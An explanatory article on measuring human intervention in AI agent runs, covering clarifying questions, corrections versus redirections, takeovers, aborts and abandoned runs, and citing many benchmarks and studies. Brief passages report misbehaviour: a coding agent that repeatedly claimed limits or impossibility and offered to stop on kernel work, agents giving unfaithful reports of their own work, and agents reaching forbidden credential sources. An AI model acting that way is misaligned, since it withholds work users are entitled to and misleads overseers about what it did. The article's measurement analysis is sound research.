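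Real answers can be worse than that. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. All four runs failed, but the agent passed on the original request without asking a question.

Developers can also train agents to ask more or fewer questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks it hadn't seen in training. Rewarding an agent for needing few answers would probably teach it to stop asking.

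Theory also gives a reason not to treat frequent questions as a fault. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep working while it waits for a reply. If the agent has other useful work to do, the best policy can be to ask sooner, even though the human then answers more questions.

### Why count them?

If answers never count, an agent can hand its work back to the person without hurting its score. In the extreme case, it could ask the developer how to do each step of the invoice task, type in the replies, and finish with no interventions on record.

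*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a milder form of this. A person worked with coding agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Claude Code asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. It also claimed 126 times in its messages that there was a limit or that something was impossible. A script that ran whenever the agent tried to finish sent it back to work 59 times.

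If the person had chosen to stop each time, the log would show a few clarifying answers and a run that ended normally, even though the agent had in effect asked for permission to give up. At the turning points the researchers could verify, the person's own questions prompted a measurement that changed the course of the work. The agent already had the tools to make each of these measurements.

Answering questions takes up the supervisor's time, just as giving approvals does. Even a good question can delay the run by a whole night if the developer has just gone home, so anyone measuring how long an agent can work unattended should count every question that stops it.

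### Counting only answers the agent could have found

A compromise is to count an answer as an intervention only if the agent could have found it without the person. If the shop's other exports all use the European date format, a question about the format counts against the agent, but it doesn't count if nothing in the project indicates which format to use. This rule penalizes an agent for asking the user to do work it could do itself, but not for asking what only the user knows.

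Under this rule, none of the *HiL-Bench* questions that addressed a blocker would count, because the agent couldn't have found the answers itself. The questions that didn't address a blocker are a rough proxy for those that would count. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 0.4 of these per database task, Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4.3. GPT-5.3-Codex still scores best, even though it left 86% of the blockers unresolved. The rule removes the penalty for good questions, but it doesn't capture the questions an agent should have asked and didn't. Those omissions show up only later, as corrections or failed runs, so the count needs to be reported with a measure of success.

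The words "could have found" should also be limited to what the agent could find with the access it was given. An agent might be able to find a database password by searching the developer's private files, but it shouldn't search them. *AM-Bench* fails any run in which the agent opens a forbidden source of credentials, even if the final result is correct.

The time needed to find an answer also matters. If the agent would need two hours of searching to learn something the developer can say in five seconds, asking is the better choice. *HiL-Bench* handles this by requiring that an agent couldn't find the answer within its allotted number of steps. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide how much searching is reasonable. An agent that keeps searching after it asks, as in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, may find the answer first and withdraw the question. In that case no human has acted, so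 there is no intervention to count.

The compromise rule doesn't count bad questions that neither the agent nor the user could answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a language model to sort a customer-service agent's questions into useful ones and several kinds of bad ones. A question is "redundant" if the agent already has the answer or can work it out, and these are roughly the questions the compromise rule counts. Other bad questions are ones the user can't answer, ones that address the wrong gap in information, and ones asked at the wrong time. These also waste the user's time, and a stricter rule would count them. The model judges each question by what the agent knew or could look up when it asked, and ignores how the user might reply. This is sensible because a helpful reply can make an unnecessary question look necessary.

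Choices between approaches are the hardest to judge. Some depend on the user's taste, while the agent could settle others by trying both options and measuring the result. In Anthropic's breakdown, if Claude could have collected all the diagnostic information itself and every choice was the user's to make, 21% of its stops would count. If Claude could also have settled every choice, 56% would. Anyone who uses the rule should decide how to treat choices before looking at the results.

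## When is a follow-up message a correction, a redirection or simply the next request?

Approvals and clarifying answers are easy to find in a log because the agent stopped and asked for them. People send most other messages unprompted after the agent has finished a turn, and the wording often doesn't show why. "Make the export a PDF" could be a complaint, which is evidence that the agent made a mistake, or it could be a change of mind or a new request, which is not.

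### Compare the message with the request

The test is to compare the message with everything the person had asked for when the agent did the work.

- If the agent departed from the request, the message is a correction. The developer asked for a PDF and got a spreadsheet.
- If the agent did what the person asked, and the person now wants that work to be different, the message is a redirection. The developer asked for a spreadsheet, got one, and now prefers a PDF.
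- If the finished work can stay as it is and the person wants something more, the message is the next request. The developer keeps the spreadsheet and wants a PDF as well. This isn't an intervention, because it begins a new run.

A request also covers requirements too obvious to state. Kim and colleagues, who replay recorded coding sessions with new agents, have a language model list the goals of each session. A goal qualifies if the user asked for it or if something the user asked for requires it. By that standard, an agent that delivers a spreadsheet that won't open has departed from the request, although the user never said that the file must open. Tests or documentation that the recorded agent added on its own don't count as goals, even if the user accepted them.

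Such a list is good for judging the final result but not for classifying messages, because it records only the user's latest instruction on each point. If the developer switches to a PDF halfway through, the list specifies a PDF, and the earlier spreadsheet looks like a mistake. The test needs the request as it stood before the switch. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark in which the workspace changes while the agent is working, categorizes corrective feedback, which leaves the goal unchanged, separately from a revised goal.

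### Hard cases

Suppose the agent makes the export button green and the developer, who never mentioned a colour, asks for blue. If every other button in the shop is blue, the message is a correction, because the agent could have seen that. If the other buttons come in all colours, the message is a redirection, because the developer has added a requirement. As with clarifying answers, the agent is responsible only for what it could have found.

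Once the developer has said "blue", the colour is part of the request, so if the agent makes a second green button, the developer needs to correct it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes software that works this way, turning a user's corrections into standing rules for later tasks. The software leaves out instructions that applied only to the task at hand and removes a rule only when the user explicitly takes it back.

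Users often state requirements late. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions, and found 331 that corrected or clarified something. Of these, 178 pointed out a discrepancy in the agent's work. Another 152 stated what the user wanted without saying that anything was wrong, and these are the hardest to classify with the test. Some repeat a requirement the agent had ignored, while others state one for the first time. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that users often settle their criteria only after seeing some output, in which case even a good question at the start wouldn't have brought out the preference.

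A person may report a bug two turns after the agent introduced it. Suppose the developer accepts the export, asks for a print button, and then notices that the export leaves out credit notes. Reporting this corrects the first task, since the fault was there when the agent delivered the work and the developer just hadn't noticed it. A log that ties each message to the turn just before it would wrongly record a correction to the print button. Kim and colleagues avoid this by having a model read the whole session, so it can list an action that nobody objected to at the time if later events show that it caused a problem.

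The cause of a late bug still needs checking. The agent may have broken a working export while adding the print button, in which case the message is still a correction, but of the second task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that 11.4% of requirements that agents had already met failed at a later check. If a colleague caused the bug by changing the invoice database in the meantime, the agent hasn't departed from anything it was asked to do, and the bug report is simply the next request.

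People also change the approach when the agent gets stuck. If the agent's approach could never have produced the export the developer asked for, "try another library" is a correction. If the approach would have worked and the developer just prefers the other library, it's a redirection. Often nobody knows which is true, because the run stops before the first approach either works or fails. A careful count should have an "unclear" category for these cases.

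Questions can be corrections too. *SWE-chat*'s labelling instructions give "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that doesn't push back. Kim and colleagues' instructions count a question as a correction if it expresses doubt about a choice the agent made. The same message could get either label, depending on whether the user is curious or doubts the choice.

Tone doesn't reliably identify a correction either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases where an agent misreported its own work. One user asked "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?", and the agent found that the right number was ten. About a quarter of the messages that first challenged a false report were not labeled "dissatisfied".

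In the same study, dealing with a false report took an average of 4.29 user turns, with a median of 3, so counting messages would give about four interventions for one mistake. Some of the extra messages are still useful evidence, because an agent that needs telling three times is worse than one that needs telling once. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, only 15.4% of the stages that failed their first check became fully correct within the two revisions allowed. The simplest remedy is to report both the number of faults and the number of messages.

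A single message can accept some work, correct some and start a new task, as in "Good, but the dates are wrong, and add a print button." That message should count as one correction.

### Half of all turns, or one in twenty?

*SWE-chat* is the largest public record of how often people send such messages. Its September 2026 release contains over 229,000 user messages from almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public code projects. The developers installed a tool from the company Entire that logs coding sessions and links them to commits, and chose to make the logs public. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

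The researchers sorted the ways in which users resist or redirect the agent into four categories:

- A *correction* supplies missing context, fixes a misunderstanding, or changes the requirements or direction.
- A *rejection* refuses or reverts the agent's work without saying what should replace it.
- A *failure report* says that the result doesn't work.
- An *interruption* stops the agent in the middle of a turn.

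The first three are what the researchers call pushback. Interruptions appear directly in the logs, but identifying pushback requires reading the messages. Because there were so many, the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to classify each message in the context of the conversation before it.

To check the labels, two of the researchers independently classified 90 messages as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. They agreed on 80, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed on 85 about whether the message was pushback at all. They then settled their disagreements and added 10 messages from a pilot round, for a total of 100 reference labels.

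The model did much worse than the people. It matched 67% of the reference labels across the four options and 79% on the simpler question. GPT-5.4 reached 74% and 83%, but the researchers judged it too expensive, because each label requires reading the whole session up to that point.

The published rates cover only the Claude Code sessions. Each of the three figures could serve as "the" intervention rate.

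| What counts | Share of turns | Per ten turns | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 4.5% | 0.45 | The agent hardly needs supervision |
| Pushback | 45.7% | 4.6 | People object to nearly every second response |
| Either | 50.2% | 5.0 | A person has to steer the agent half the time |

The interruption rate is the most reliable of the three because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it's the least informative. Half of the turns last under about 20 seconds, so a user who sees a mistake can usually wait for the agent to finish and then complain.

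The pushback rate includes those complaints, but it mixes corrections with redirections. Under the labelling instructions, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as a correction, although the user has changed their mind and the agent has done nothing wrong. "Change the button color to blue" counts as an ordinary next step. Under the test above, both would normally be redirections. So neither the 45.7% nor the 50.2% is the share of turns in which the agent made a mistake.

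Other labels in the dataset suggest that complete changes of goal are fairly rare. A model classified users by their behaviour over a whole session and labelled them "mind changers" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise demands about how the agent carries it out. But these demands may include many requirements that the user hadn't stated before.

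The model's errors matter as well. If it is right 79% of the time both for messages that are pushback and for those that aren't, the true rate p satisfies

0.79p + 0.21(1 − p) = 0.457

which gives about 43%. If all of its errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, about 67%. The researchers themselves advise against taking the model's labels at face value.

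Liu and colleagues' sample suggests a lower figure for pushback. They found that 33% of follow-up messages were corrective or clarifying, and not all clarifications are pushback. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they drew on a smaller pool of 41,211 messages, covered more than one agent and set aside messages they couldn't resolve.

The people in *SWE-chat* aren't typical developers either. They adopted a new tool early and work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work may never reach the dataset, so some of the worst failures are probably missing. The pushback rate also depends heavily on the type of work. It was 74% for user interfaces, where people may find it especially hard to say what they want before they see it.

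### What kind of help do people give?

*Atria Dawn* (2026), which introduces an AI model of that name, includes a study of how the model's developers worked with agents while building it. The study covers 769 tasks by 56 participants, all of whom worked on the project. For each task, participants recalled the most consequential difficulty and how the work got moving again. They gave usable answers for 588 tasks.

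| How the work resumed | Share of the 588 tasks |
|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified the requirements | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person sorted out resources | 2.2% |
| A person took over | 0.7% |
| The agent recovered by itself | 23.0% |
| Nobody resolved it | 1.0% |

People therefore helped in 76.0% of these tasks, nearly always by telling the agent something. If only hands-on work counted as intervention, the figure would be 3.9%. This gap is even wider than the one between interruptions and pushback in *SWE-chat*, and in both cases the narrower definition excludes most of what people do.

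We can't tell from the survey how many of these were corrections. "Added context" could mean repeating an instruction the agent had ignored, answering its question, or mentioning a requirement for the first time. A change of method could be a correction or a redirection, as explained above. The 76.0% measures how often people helped an agent out of trouble, regardless of who caused it.

The 76.0% also covers only tasks with a recorded difficulty, not all tasks. If nobody helped with any of the other 181, the share of all tasks that needed help would be 58%. Relying on memory probably pushes the 76.0% up, because people are likely to remember a problem they had to solve themselves, while an agent can fix its own mistake without anyone noticing. And the participants were describing their own project, in a paper that argues for the continuing importance of human judgement.

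The broad picture does fit other evidence. *Atria Dawn* cites an OpenAI report in which more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

### Do edits after delivery count?

A developer who finds an invoice missing from the export can tell the agent or can open the file and fix it. The agent made the same mistake either way. If only messages count, an agent looks more reliable when its users find it quicker to repair its work than to explain what is wrong. Edits just after a run should therefore count when they repair a departure from the request. (Steps that the person carries out while the run is still going are takeovers.)

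In the *Atria Dawn* survey, participants reported that 354 of 627 main outputs (56.5%) needed substantive revision. The AI made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of those cases, and a person edited the work directly in 19.2%. A count of messages alone could miss these direct edits, which affected about 11% of all outputs.

Edits are harder to classify than messages because an edit doesn't come with a reason. *SWE-chat* compares the code that agents wrote with the code that developers committed. It found that 59.4% of the lines agents produced survived, excluding sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. People deleted 29.8%, agents overwrote 8.1%, and people overwrote the rest. Of the lines still there when the agent finished, 65.4% survived.

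This doesn't mean that 40% of the agent's work needed intervention. A developer can delete a 500-line file in one act, perhaps because it was a throwaway script that had served its purpose. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form, so most deletions are discarded code, though the code wasn't necessarily wrong. When the agent overwrites its own code, it often does so after a user complains, so counting both the complaint and the lost lines would record the same fault twice.

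Code can also survive more often because people check it less. The survival rate was 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. The agent may have done better work in the first group, or users may have checked it less closely.

Pull requests show more clearly when work has been delivered. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers review and then either merge or close. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in its first months, between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 475, of which 261 (54.9%) were unchanged and 214 (45.1%) had at least one further commit added before the merge.

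The same developers' own pull requests went in unchanged only slightly more often (58.5%) than the agent's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Changing code during review is normal whoever wrote it, so the changes to almost half of the agent's pull requests don't show that its work needed human repair that often. The more informative measure is how much more often people have to change an agent's work than a colleague's.

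Some of the changes to the agent's pull requests weren't corrections. Among the revised pull requests, 47.7% received bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes, 23.4% style changes and 15.4% new features, with some receiving several kinds. In one that gained a feature, the agent had built a basic function for commenting on code, and the revision extended it to comments that span several lines. That extension is a redirection or the next request, unless the original request asked for it. In 41.1% of the revised pull requests, later commits listed Claude as a co-author, so people didn't make all the changes by hand.

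A stricter rule gives a much smaller figure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked 364 merged pull requests from five coding agents for visible signs that a reviewer had intervened. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer committed changes directly. They found no such signs in 79.1%, and the remaining 5.5% were unclear.

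Watanabe and colleagues found changes in 45.1% of merged pull requests, while Peralta and colleagues found reviewer involvement in 15.4%. Their different counting rules explain some of the gap. A developer who privately tells the agent to fix something leaves a second commit but no review comment, so only Watanabe and colleagues would count it. The samples also differ. Peralta and colleagues' sample had only eight pull requests from Claude Code, none with visible reviewer involvement. Among the other four agents, the rate ranged from 1 in 167 for OpenAI's Codex to 29 in 49 for GitHub's Copilot. Peralta and colleagues think the projects' own review habits account for part of that range.

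Review comments can also be instructions to the agent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 25.92% of human review comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.63% on human-written ones. If a reviewer tells the agent to fix a failing test and it does, the run has effectively continued, so the comment should count like any other correction.

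The merge is a sensible place to stop counting because that is when the project accepts the work, but some faults only show up afterwards. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. A later bug fix touched at least one of the same files in 22.9% of cases. The share fell to 4.5% when people and a language model checked whether the fix repaired something the agent had introduced. Half of the fixes arrived within the first week. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones in the same projects.

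These late repairs belong in a separate figure with a stated time limit, such as 30 days. Without a limit, older runs would look worse only because people have had longer to find the faults. Many of the repairs may not involve a human edit, since the agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while people opened 27.4%. But a person may have found the bug and told the agent to fix it, so 27.4% is a minimum for human involvement.

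## How should takeovers and aborts be counted?

Takeovers are hard to count because they can last for one click or an hour, and aborts are hard to count because aborted runs are often missing from the data. Both look easier to count than messages because logs record who clicked and when the agent stopped.

### Where does a takeover begin and end?

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* counts an unbroken stretch of human steps as one takeover, so a takeover ends when the agent next acts. The researchers applied this to CowCorpus, their collection of 400 web runs. For each person they computed:

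- frequency = takeovers ÷ all steps, human and agent
- intensity = human steps ÷ agent steps
- handback rate = takeovers after which the agent acted again ÷ all takeovers

Suppose a web agent has to download a year of invoices from a supplier's website. The run takes 12 steps, and a human supervisor carries out four of them. In the table, A is a step by the agent and H is a step by the supervisor.

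| Run | Steps | Takeovers | Frequency | Intensity | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long takeover | AAAAAHHHHAAA | 1 | 8% | 50% | 100% |
| Four brief ones | AAHAAHAAHAHA | 4 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| The person finishes | AAAAAAAAHHHH | 1 | 8% | 50% | 0% |

The run with four brief takeovers looks four times as bad as the run with one long takeover if we count takeovers, but the same if we count human steps. The four brief takeovers probably kept the supervisor at the screen for most of the run, while the long one suggests that the agent couldn't do a whole part of the task, such as setting the date filter. When the person finishes the run, only the handback rate shows that the agent never resumed work.

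Dividing by the number of steps also makes slow agents look better. If an agent visits 12 needless pages before a run's only takeover, its takeover frequency falls from 8% to 4%. Counting takeovers per run avoids this problem.

If the supervisor pauses the agent, looks at the page and lets it continue, that is an interruption but not a takeover, because the human took no steps. If the supervisor hands back control and takes it again after one agent step, that counts as two takeovers under the definition, though most people would call it one. A counting rule could merge takeovers that are only a step or two apart, if the allowed gap is set in advance.

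Even the number of human steps is less solid than a direct count, because it partly depends on a model's output. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes the browser extension that produced the CowCorpus data. The agent shows each proposed step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent, work on the page and press a button to resume it. The extension records the person's raw clicks and scrolling, some of which have nothing to do with the task, and GPT-4o turns them into a clean list of steps.

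Ou and colleagues also show why it helps to report both the number of takeovers and the number of steps people carry out. Three of the researchers supervised agents on 27 web tasks, using two models that are now old. They took over 0.73 times per task with GPT-4o and 1.15 times with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which is 1.6 times as often. They carried out 1.14 steps per task with GPT-4o and 4.15 with Llama, which is 3.6 times as many. Counting only takeovers hides most of the difference between the models, because people did more in each takeover with the weaker one.

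### One agent, twenty supervisors

The CowCorpus researchers recruited 20 people. Each did 10 tasks from an existing benchmark and 10 of their own choosing, all with the same agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers then grouped the participants by how often they took over, how much they did, when they did it and whether they handed control back.

| Style | How often they took over | When | Did they hand back control? |
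|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier in the run | Consistently |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom, often finishing the task themselves |

The researchers set the clustering method to find four groups among only 20 people, so the exact number of styles isn't very meaningful. But people differed even though they all used the same agent and half of the tasks were the same for everyone, which matters when counting takeovers. If one company's testers are mostly hands-off and another's are mostly hands-on, their takeover figures could differ even if they test the same agent. Comparing two agents fairly requires having the same supervisors oversee both.

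Participants gave three broad motives for stepping in:

- *Fixing errors.* The agent chose the wrong item, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. One agent picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- *Unmet preferences.* The agent ignored a requirement, such as shoes under $100, or the user hadn't given one. Some users realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent's choice.
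- *Helping with difficult pages.* The agent struggled with a drop-down menu or a captcha, or part of the page didn't load. Some people also took control early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

The motive for a takeover doesn't by itself show whether the agent was at fault. Under the test for follow-up messages, a supervisor who fixes the price filter for the shoes is correcting the agent by hand, while one who swaps the toothpaste is redirecting it. A good log would record each takeover and whether it was a correction or a redirection.

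### How much did people do?

On the standard tasks in CowCorpus, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. The person therefore took 1.6 of the 8.7 total steps, or 18%. The intensity formula instead divides the person's steps by the agent's, which gives 1.6/7.1, or 23%.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports a figure of 21.63%, which its formula defines as a ratio to the agent's steps and its table caption describes as a percentage of human actions. Neither calculation gives that figure, even allowing for rounding. The researchers may have averaged each person's ratio instead of pooling all the steps, but they don't say so. Measured by time, the person's share was 20% (23.9 seconds out of 117.0).

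These figures are close because people did little of the work. If p is the person's share of all steps, the ratio to the agent's steps is

p / (1 − p)

which is 11% when p is 10%, but 100% when p is 50%. In the test by Ou and colleagues, people working with Llama took 47% of all steps, which is 87% of the number the agent took. Somebody who compares a share from one study with a ratio from another could easily conclude that the second agent needed twice as much help.

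CowCorpus also has a larger discrepancy in its count of human steps. The researchers report 1,476, or 3.7 per task, but their averages of 1.6 for standard tasks and 0.9 for free-form ones imply only about 500. The agent's total (2,748 steps, or 6.9 per task) does fit the averages. The researchers don't explain the gap in the appendix. The 1,476 figure may include raw clicks that were later removed in the clean-up. People took about 16% or 35% of all the steps in the dataset, depending on which figure is right.

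The time figures also understate the work of supervision. A participant who acted for 24 seconds had to watch the agent for the other 93, ready to object within five seconds.

### Does the agent carry on after a handback?

CowCorpus counts a handback as soon as the agent takes one more step, even a useless one, but resuming the task properly is harder. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents by having a user interrupt them while they report results. The agents were instructed to resume afterwards. On average, they did so 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% after a question, although they answered every question. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses, but its omission rate for the information it still had to report was 43%. These are interruptions rather than takeovers, but an agent that loses its place after a question may well lose it after a takeover.

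*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) offers a stricter measure. It studies web agents whose users change the request partway through a run. It reports the share of runs that succeed within k actions after the interruption, and compares each run with the same task done without interruption. The same measure would work for takeovers. If 8 of 10 runs succeed within five agent actions after the handback, the score at k = 5 is 80%. An agent that takes one confused step before the supervisor takes control again would get no credit under this measure, although CowCorpus would credit it with a handback.

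A simpler check is who took the last step. In the test by Ou and colleagues, person and agent together completed 95% of tasks with GPT-4o and 81% with Llama. With GPT-4o, the agent took the last step in 52% of tasks and the person in 43%. With Llama, the agent did so in 5% and the person in 76%. This check can also mislead, since a person could do all the difficult work and leave the agent to press "submit".

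### Planned handovers

Some takeovers are part of the design. A shopping agent may stop at the payment page so that the buyer can enter their card details, and a coding agent may stop for a password. If a product or policy requires the handover, it belongs in a separate column, like a mandated approval. The test is whether a flawless agent would have handed over too. It usually would at a captcha, because websites use captchas to keep machines out, but it wouldn't need help with a drop-down menu.

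A planned handover can include unplanned help. Suppose the buyer enters the card number, notices that the delivery address is wrong and fixes that too. CowCorpus's definition counts this as one takeover, but fixing the address is a correction and should be counted separately. Similarly, if the agent logs itself out by mistake and needs the password again, the second handover is the agent's fault, even though company policy doesn't allow it to know the password.

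Planned handovers also distort the handback rate. If payment is the last step of the task, the rate is 0% for a run that went as intended, so it's best to leave planned handovers out of the calculation.

People also reserve steps for themselves even when no policy requires it. In 7% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as manual testing, deployment or committing code. If a developer says at the start that they will deploy the code themselves, the handover is planned. If they decide halfway through, the log needs to record the reason, which could be habit or distrust of what the agent has just done.

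Agents can also start unplanned takeovers. PlowPilot, an agent built by the CowCorpus researchers, uses models trained to predict when a user would step in, and asks for help at those moments. The 16 people who tried it rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original agent's users had rated the original. But if the agent asks for help because it can't operate a menu, the person still has to operate the menu. Counting only human-initiated takeovers would make PlowPilot look more reliable than the original, though both use the same underlying agent to carry out the steps.

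### When person and agent work at the same time

All of this assumes that either the human or the agent is in control at any moment, but not both. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied professional designers who could edit a design while an agent was working on it.

In the first study, with 10 designers, the agent couldn't tell its own changes from theirs and sometimes reverted or misread their edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working. A count would have shown fewer interventions because intervening had gone badly, though people usually take a low count to mean nearly the opposite.

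The researchers then built CLEO, an agent that tracks who changed what and updates its plan only when the designer's edits conflict with it. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns. In 34% of turns they worked alongside the agent. They edited the element it was working on, did one of its pending subtasks, or changed one item to show how they wanted the rest to look. They also copied its unfinished work to use or develop separately.

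How often designers intervened depends heavily on whether this kind of work counts.

| What counts | Turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | 18 | 7% |
| Stopping it or giving it instructions | 79 | 31% |
| Stopping it, giving it instructions or working alongside it | 115 | 45% |

Even a broad definition of intervention shouldn't include all 115 turns. Some instructions give the agent a new task unrelated to the current one, and these shouldn't count because they are just the next request. Copying the agent's work to use elsewhere shouldn't count either, because it doesn't affect what the agent does or delivers. It should count when a designer completes one of the agent's pending subtasks, because that changes what the agent does. There may be no unbroken stretch of human control, so it makes more sense to count one intervention per affected subtask than to count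 stretches.

Son and colleagues also identified six triggers that led designers to stop watching and do something:

| Trigger | Share of turns | What designers did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the task | 10.6% | Worked alongside, directed or stopped it |
| The quality of its work dropped | 15.3% | Worked alongside, directed or stopped it |
| Its unfinished work gave them an idea | 4.3% | Worked alongside |
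| They wanted to see or use results sooner | 14.5% | Worked alongside |
| The work had reached a stage that needed fine detail | 9.8% | Worked alongside |
| They thought of a new task for it | 15.3% | Directed or stopped it |

Only the first two concern a problem with the agent. One or both occurred in between 15% and 26% of turns, depending on how often they overlapped. Much of what designers did alongside the agent is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the agent is.

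When something went wrong, the response depended partly on the designer's situation. Designers tended to work alongside the agent if they had nothing else to do and found it easier to show what they wanted than to explain it. They gave instructions if they had other work and expected the agent to understand. They stopped it if they didn't know how to intervene or thought it couldn't do the task. Some noticed a problem and did nothing, because they were busy and correcting the agent seemed like too much trouble. The same mistake could therefore be logged as a takeover, a correction or a stop, or not be logged at all.

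### Why do people stop a run?

Stopping the agent is an abort only if the run ends there. When Claude Code users interrupt to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), they presumably want the agent to continue. Aborts are more likely among the 17% of interruptions where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and the 7% where users had enough help to continue on their own.

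The reason for an abort matters because it changes what the run says about the agent:

- *The supervisor stops a failure.* The developer stops the agent from rewriting the payment page. This is a failed run.
- *The supervisor gives up on a slow run.* After an hour, the developer writes the export button by hand. The agent failed to deliver in time, but a more patient developer might have got a result, so the log should record how long this one waited.
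- *The supervisor already has enough.* The developer mainly needed to know which file creates the invoices. The agent finds it and keeps working, so the developer stops it. The run gave the developer what they needed, although a log may show it as unfinished.

Anthropic's categories don't cleanly separate interruptions caused by an agent's fault from other interruptions. "Slow, hanging, or excessive" could describe an agent that has crashed or one that is doing careful work for an impatient user. The five listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions. Still, at least 19% of interruptions had a stated reason that doesn't imply a fault by the agent. In these cases, the user had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed the requirements (5%).

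What a person does after stopping a run can help show why they stopped it. If they commit the partial work, the agent had probably done as much as they needed. If they open a new session and type the same request, the first run probably failed. Asking them to choose a reason when they press stop would be better, as long as it takes only one click.

Aborts also need their own rate because they carry too little weight in a simple count of interventions. A run that the supervisor rescues with five corrections adds five to the total, while a run that the supervisor abandons after a minute because the agent is doing so badly adds only one. The worse agent can therefore score better on interventions per run.

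### Aborted and abandoned runs that go missing

Sometimes a developer abandons a run without stopping it, for example by never answering the agent's question. This leaves no human act to count as an intervention, so a careless analysis could treat the run as one that needed no help.

Suppose a team starts 100 runs. The agent completes 60 unaided and 20 with help. Supervisors abort 12 and silently abandon 8.

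- If the team drops the 20 unfinished runs, the agent completed 60 of 80 unaided, or 75%.
- If the team keeps every run but looks only for the absence of interventions, the abandoned runs pass too, which gives 68%.
- If the team keeps every run and requires completion, the figure is 60%.
- If 3 of the 12 aborts came from people who already had what they needed, and the team treats those as successes, it's 63%.

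The agent's behaviour is identical in all four cases. Dropping unfinished runs distorts the results most, because it removes the runs that went worst. If people give up on the runs that would have needed the most help, the remaining runs need less help on average, which can make a worse agent look better.

*SWE-chat* shows how large the effect could be in real data. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, with an average of 73.2. If a share a of all sessions is missing because users abandoned them, and each of those deserves a zero, the true average is

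73.2 × (1 − a)

which is 65.9 if 10% are missing, 58.6 if 20% are, and 51.2 if 30% are. Nobody knows the actual share. Zero is also harsh, since some of those users may have left with what they needed. But the sessions that did reach the dataset suggest that early endings matter. When the researchers read the 50 lowest-rated ones, users who interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful were among the most common failures.

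CowCorpus has a similar gap because participants could try each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. With 400 tasks, as many as 800 other attempts could be missing from the dataset. Participants had reason to submit the attempt that went best, so the published runs may understate how often they needed to take over.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a working definition of abandonment in its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A session counts as abandoned if it hit trouble, such as errors or failed tests, it produced no lines of code, and a model classified it as failed. Among sessions that hit trouble, 19% of those with novice users were abandoned, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else, after adjusting for differences such as the kind and value of the work.

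This definition catches silent departures as well as deliberate stops, because it doesn't require a human act. But it misses a user who leaves after the agent has written 200 useless lines. Novices also abandon more often than everyone else, so the abandonment rate could rise when a product attracts many beginners, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The safest approach is to list every run when it starts and keep it in the total however it ends. A run with no activity for some fixed period, say a week, counts as abandoned. If the developer resumes it later, the team can reclassify it.

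## How can one tell whether an intervention was necessary?

An intervention is necessary if the run would have failed or caused harm without it. We can't observe this counterfactual directly, because we only see what happened when the person corrected the agent, took over or aborted the run.

Suppose the developer of the invoice button sees the agent preparing to change the shop's invoice table and tells it to work on a copy, and the run ends well. If the agent had been about to make a copy anyway, the log would contain the same message and the same good result.

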